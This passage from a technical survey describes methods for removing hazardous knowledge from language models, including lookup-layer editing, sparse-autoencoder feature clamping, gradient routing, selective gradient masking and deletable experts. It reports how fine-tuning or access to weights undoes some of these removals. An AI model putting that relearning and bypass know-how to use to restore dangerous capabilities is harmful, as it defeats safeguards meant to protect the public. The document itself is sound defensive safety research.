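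### Changing the lookup instead of the readout

These results count against causal tracing, but another way of locating facts might work better. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) suspected that methods based on the output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, favour the components that read facts out, so they searched for the MLP layers that look facts up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the logits, then the MLP layers that most affect the answer through those components.

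They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to give false answers, while training them to preserve other facts and ordinary text. They did this in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, on sets of 16 or 64 facts. The selections they compared had the same number of parameters, so the lookup layers had no advantage in size.

The relearning test was well designed. Each edited model was retrained on the correct answers for half of the edited facts, then tested on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the other half, so if the model gave them correctly again, the edit had probably left them in the network.

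After edits to the lookup layers, models relearned the old answers more slowly or not at all, and the old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. Edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse. These edits had mostly changed the readout, as Guo and colleagues expected. Comparisons with random MLP layers and with all MLP layers make it unlikely that just any selection of MLP layers would have worked as well as the lookup layers.

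This is good evidence that knowing what a component does can be more useful than knowing how much it affects the output. But Guo and colleagues retrained the lookup layers rather than deleting them, and finding those layers took manual analysis of simple facts. Broader capabilities may not have such a clear lookup stage.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) automatically locates the modules behind a whole capability. When the experimenters repeated the search with different random seeds, more than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers each time. The data stayed the same, so this stability doesn't show that other prompts for the same capability would lead to the same modules. For refusals, changing the prompts changed which regions were identified.

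### Zeroing a feature and clamping it below zero

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge by intervening on learned features. Their proxy for this knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions the model got right in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B.

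One of their features is active on text about natural selection and adaptation. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, changing its value only at tokens where it was active:

| Value of the feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (removal) | Right answer still above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability of the right answer falls |
| About −20 | One wrong answer above 99% |

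The feature's highest activation on the biology text was 10.88, so clamping it to −20 moves it at least 2.8 times as far as removing it does. The result resembles the earlier example of the duplicated feature, which only a negative value could cancel.

The clamp doesn't seem to remove the model's knowledge, since a model without that knowledge probably wouldn't be almost certain of one particular wrong answer. In Gemma-2B, pushing the activations in random directions whenever the biology features were active worked about as well as using the features' own directions. The features may therefore have served mainly to detect when to apply a disruptive push. In the newer Gemma-2-2B, however, random directions worked much less well.

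Clamping this single feature to values as low as −30 did not hurt performance on unrelated questions. Suppressing answers to more of the biology questions required clamping several features, which increased the side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared the results with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text while processing other text as before. Clamping 10 to 50 features in Gemma-2-2B could suppress about as many answers as RMU, but it did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions and less to the prediction of ordinary web text.

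*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified clamping rule preserves harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the earlier rule. Clamping still only suppresses the targeted knowledge, because it changes the activations and leaves the weights intact. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. Clamping can therefore be enough for a company that offers a model only through its own servers.

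### Does a task's circuit belong to that task?

Deleting a circuit removes a capability without damaging others only if the others don't need the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers selected the top 10% of components by integrated gradients or relevance patching. A task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of its examples. The researchers then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

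The specificity gap is the damage to a task from deleting its own circuit, minus the average damage from deleting the other tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of the components selected for one example that belong to the task's circuit:

| Components and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
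|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, deleting the circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than deleting a random set of the same size and mix of parts. These components are therefore important by the usual test, but they are important to nearly everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits found by integrated gradients had 17 components in common, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Deleting only the components that one task's circuit didn't share with another's worked for addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, it damaged other tasks about as much as the target task, or more.

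Neurons are much more specific, but different examples of a task mostly use different ones. Deleting the neurons used for one set of prompts could therefore miss neurons that matter for other prompts. For the IOI task, deleting the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The conclusions also held under mean ablation.

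Large components can also be specific to one capability, at least when they are attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K math problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while general performance fell by only 1.0% in both cases. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. The shared MLP layers may therefore explain much of the low specificity in the other study. Neither result shows how quickly training would restore the lost ability.

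### Choosing the location before training

All these methods search for a capability after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of the same name, in which the developer first chooses a part of the network to delete later, then trains the model so that the unwanted capability collects there.

The method changes only the backward pass. On text about the unwanted subject, it replaces the activations x of certain layers with

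mask × x + (1 − mask) × stop(x),

where the mask is 1 for the designated part and 0 for the rest, and "stop" has the same meaning as in the straight-through estimator. The model's output is unchanged, but the gradient reaches only the designated part, so that part does the learning.

In their largest language-model test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed the gradients for those words to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted the neurons, fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to repair it, and then retrained it for 20 steps on two hazardous biology documents. These are the prediction losses, with the lowest loss reached during retraining in the last column:

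| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| The same, without the 20 words | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion alone raised the loss on web text even more than on biology, so it was not selective. The forward pass always included the designated neurons during training, so the rest of the network had never been trained to work without them. After the repair and retraining, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. This difference is real but only about a ninth of the initial rise on biology, and retraining on two documents is a mild test of relearning.

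The second row shows that the loss also rose on words that Cloud and colleagues hadn't routed, an effect they call absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned something useful about virology, they also help predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

### Training the network to work without the part

Selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, adds the missing preparation. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

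| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The second row explains why this deletion is better supported than the others. Setting the reserved weights to zero puts the network at a corner of the cube where training has already lowered the loss, so nobody has to predict from a gradient or a soft mask whether the remaining network will work. The first row gives a reason to expect the capability to be missing, since the labelled text never changed the remaining weights.

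Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. After deletion, the model's loss on biology matched that of ordinary training with 99% less computation, compared with 95% and 96% less for two models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. The model's losses on other subjects corresponded to 5% less computation for general knowledge and 38% less for medicine, chemistry and the environment.

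But the figure for biology was already 85% before deletion. The intact model had never learned much biology, so the deletion had little to remove. This is fine for a developer who only wants a safe model, but not for one who also wants to offer the full model to vetted researchers. A version with less strict masking learned biology better, with a figure of 30% before deletion, but more of the knowledge remained afterwards, when the figure was 88%.

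For the relearning test, they fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology articles removed) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (related subjects removed too) | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

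A generally worse model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose loss on general knowledge was as high as that of the model trained with selective gradient masking. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

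### What leaks into the rest

Unlabelled text updates all the weights, so the part of the network that remains after deletion can learn from any unwanted material in it. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish capability. In one case, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. With data filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

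In the largest model used for this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Absorption probably explains the low leakage, since unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than unlabelled English did, even without any masking.

These models are tiny, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models with up to five billion parameters. It added a small removable module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the 800-million-parameter model trained on virology text, every batch updated the virology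 modules, but only half the batches updated the shared weights. When it trained on general text, the modules for one randomly chosen subject were active in a fifth of the batches, so the shared weights learned to work both with and without them.

This deliberately allows some leakage, yet removing a module came close to the effect of never training on its subject. Roland and colleagues measured what share of an ordinary model's training would give the same loss. With half the labels missing, the share for the removed subjects was 0.60 after removing modules and 0.85 after filtering. Even 0.60 is far from zero, partly because a model learns much of what it needs to predict any text from general text. After fine-tuning on 512 sequences from a removed subject, the models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, whereas the same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of a conventional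 unlearning method.

These models were also tested with modules partly removed. Turning a module up from zero to full strength raised performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. But gradient routing may not be essential for this. When all the labels were present, small adapters trained on top of a frozen general model did about as well, so keeping the subject in separate weights seems to matter more than the training rule. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

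*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. When a detector catches an unintended behaviour, only a removable adapter learns from that example. The method doubles the adapter's gradient to make up for the learning it blocks elsewhere.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

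Training a new model from scratch is expensive, and developers already have models that contain hazardous knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move this knowledge into removable parts of existing mixture-of-experts models:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weaken the originals.
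2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text runs without them and updates only the old ones. The router learns from both.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

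| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the new experts did not by itself remove most of the knowledge. The attention layers and some shared MLP layers were frozen during training, so they kept whatever knowledge they already had, and the old experts also retained some. However, in another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9%.

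The measured importance of the new experts depended on the rest of the network. In Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score by 15 points before RMU and by 32 points after it. Before RMU, the network could still answer many of the questions without them, as in a redundant pair.

The last three rows show how durable the removal is. When RMU was used alone, fine-tuning almost completely undid it, even though Jin and colleagues had taken the life sciences out of the instruction data. The best result, 42.8%, comes from fine-tuning the model while the new experts are still attached. During fine-tuning, the router sends them text related to the hazardous subject, and deleting them afterward removes what they learned.

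That protects a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the 63.0% in the row above is more relevant to them. It is much better than the 78.8% for RMU alone, but accuracy still rose by about 31 points without anyone trying to teach the model biology.
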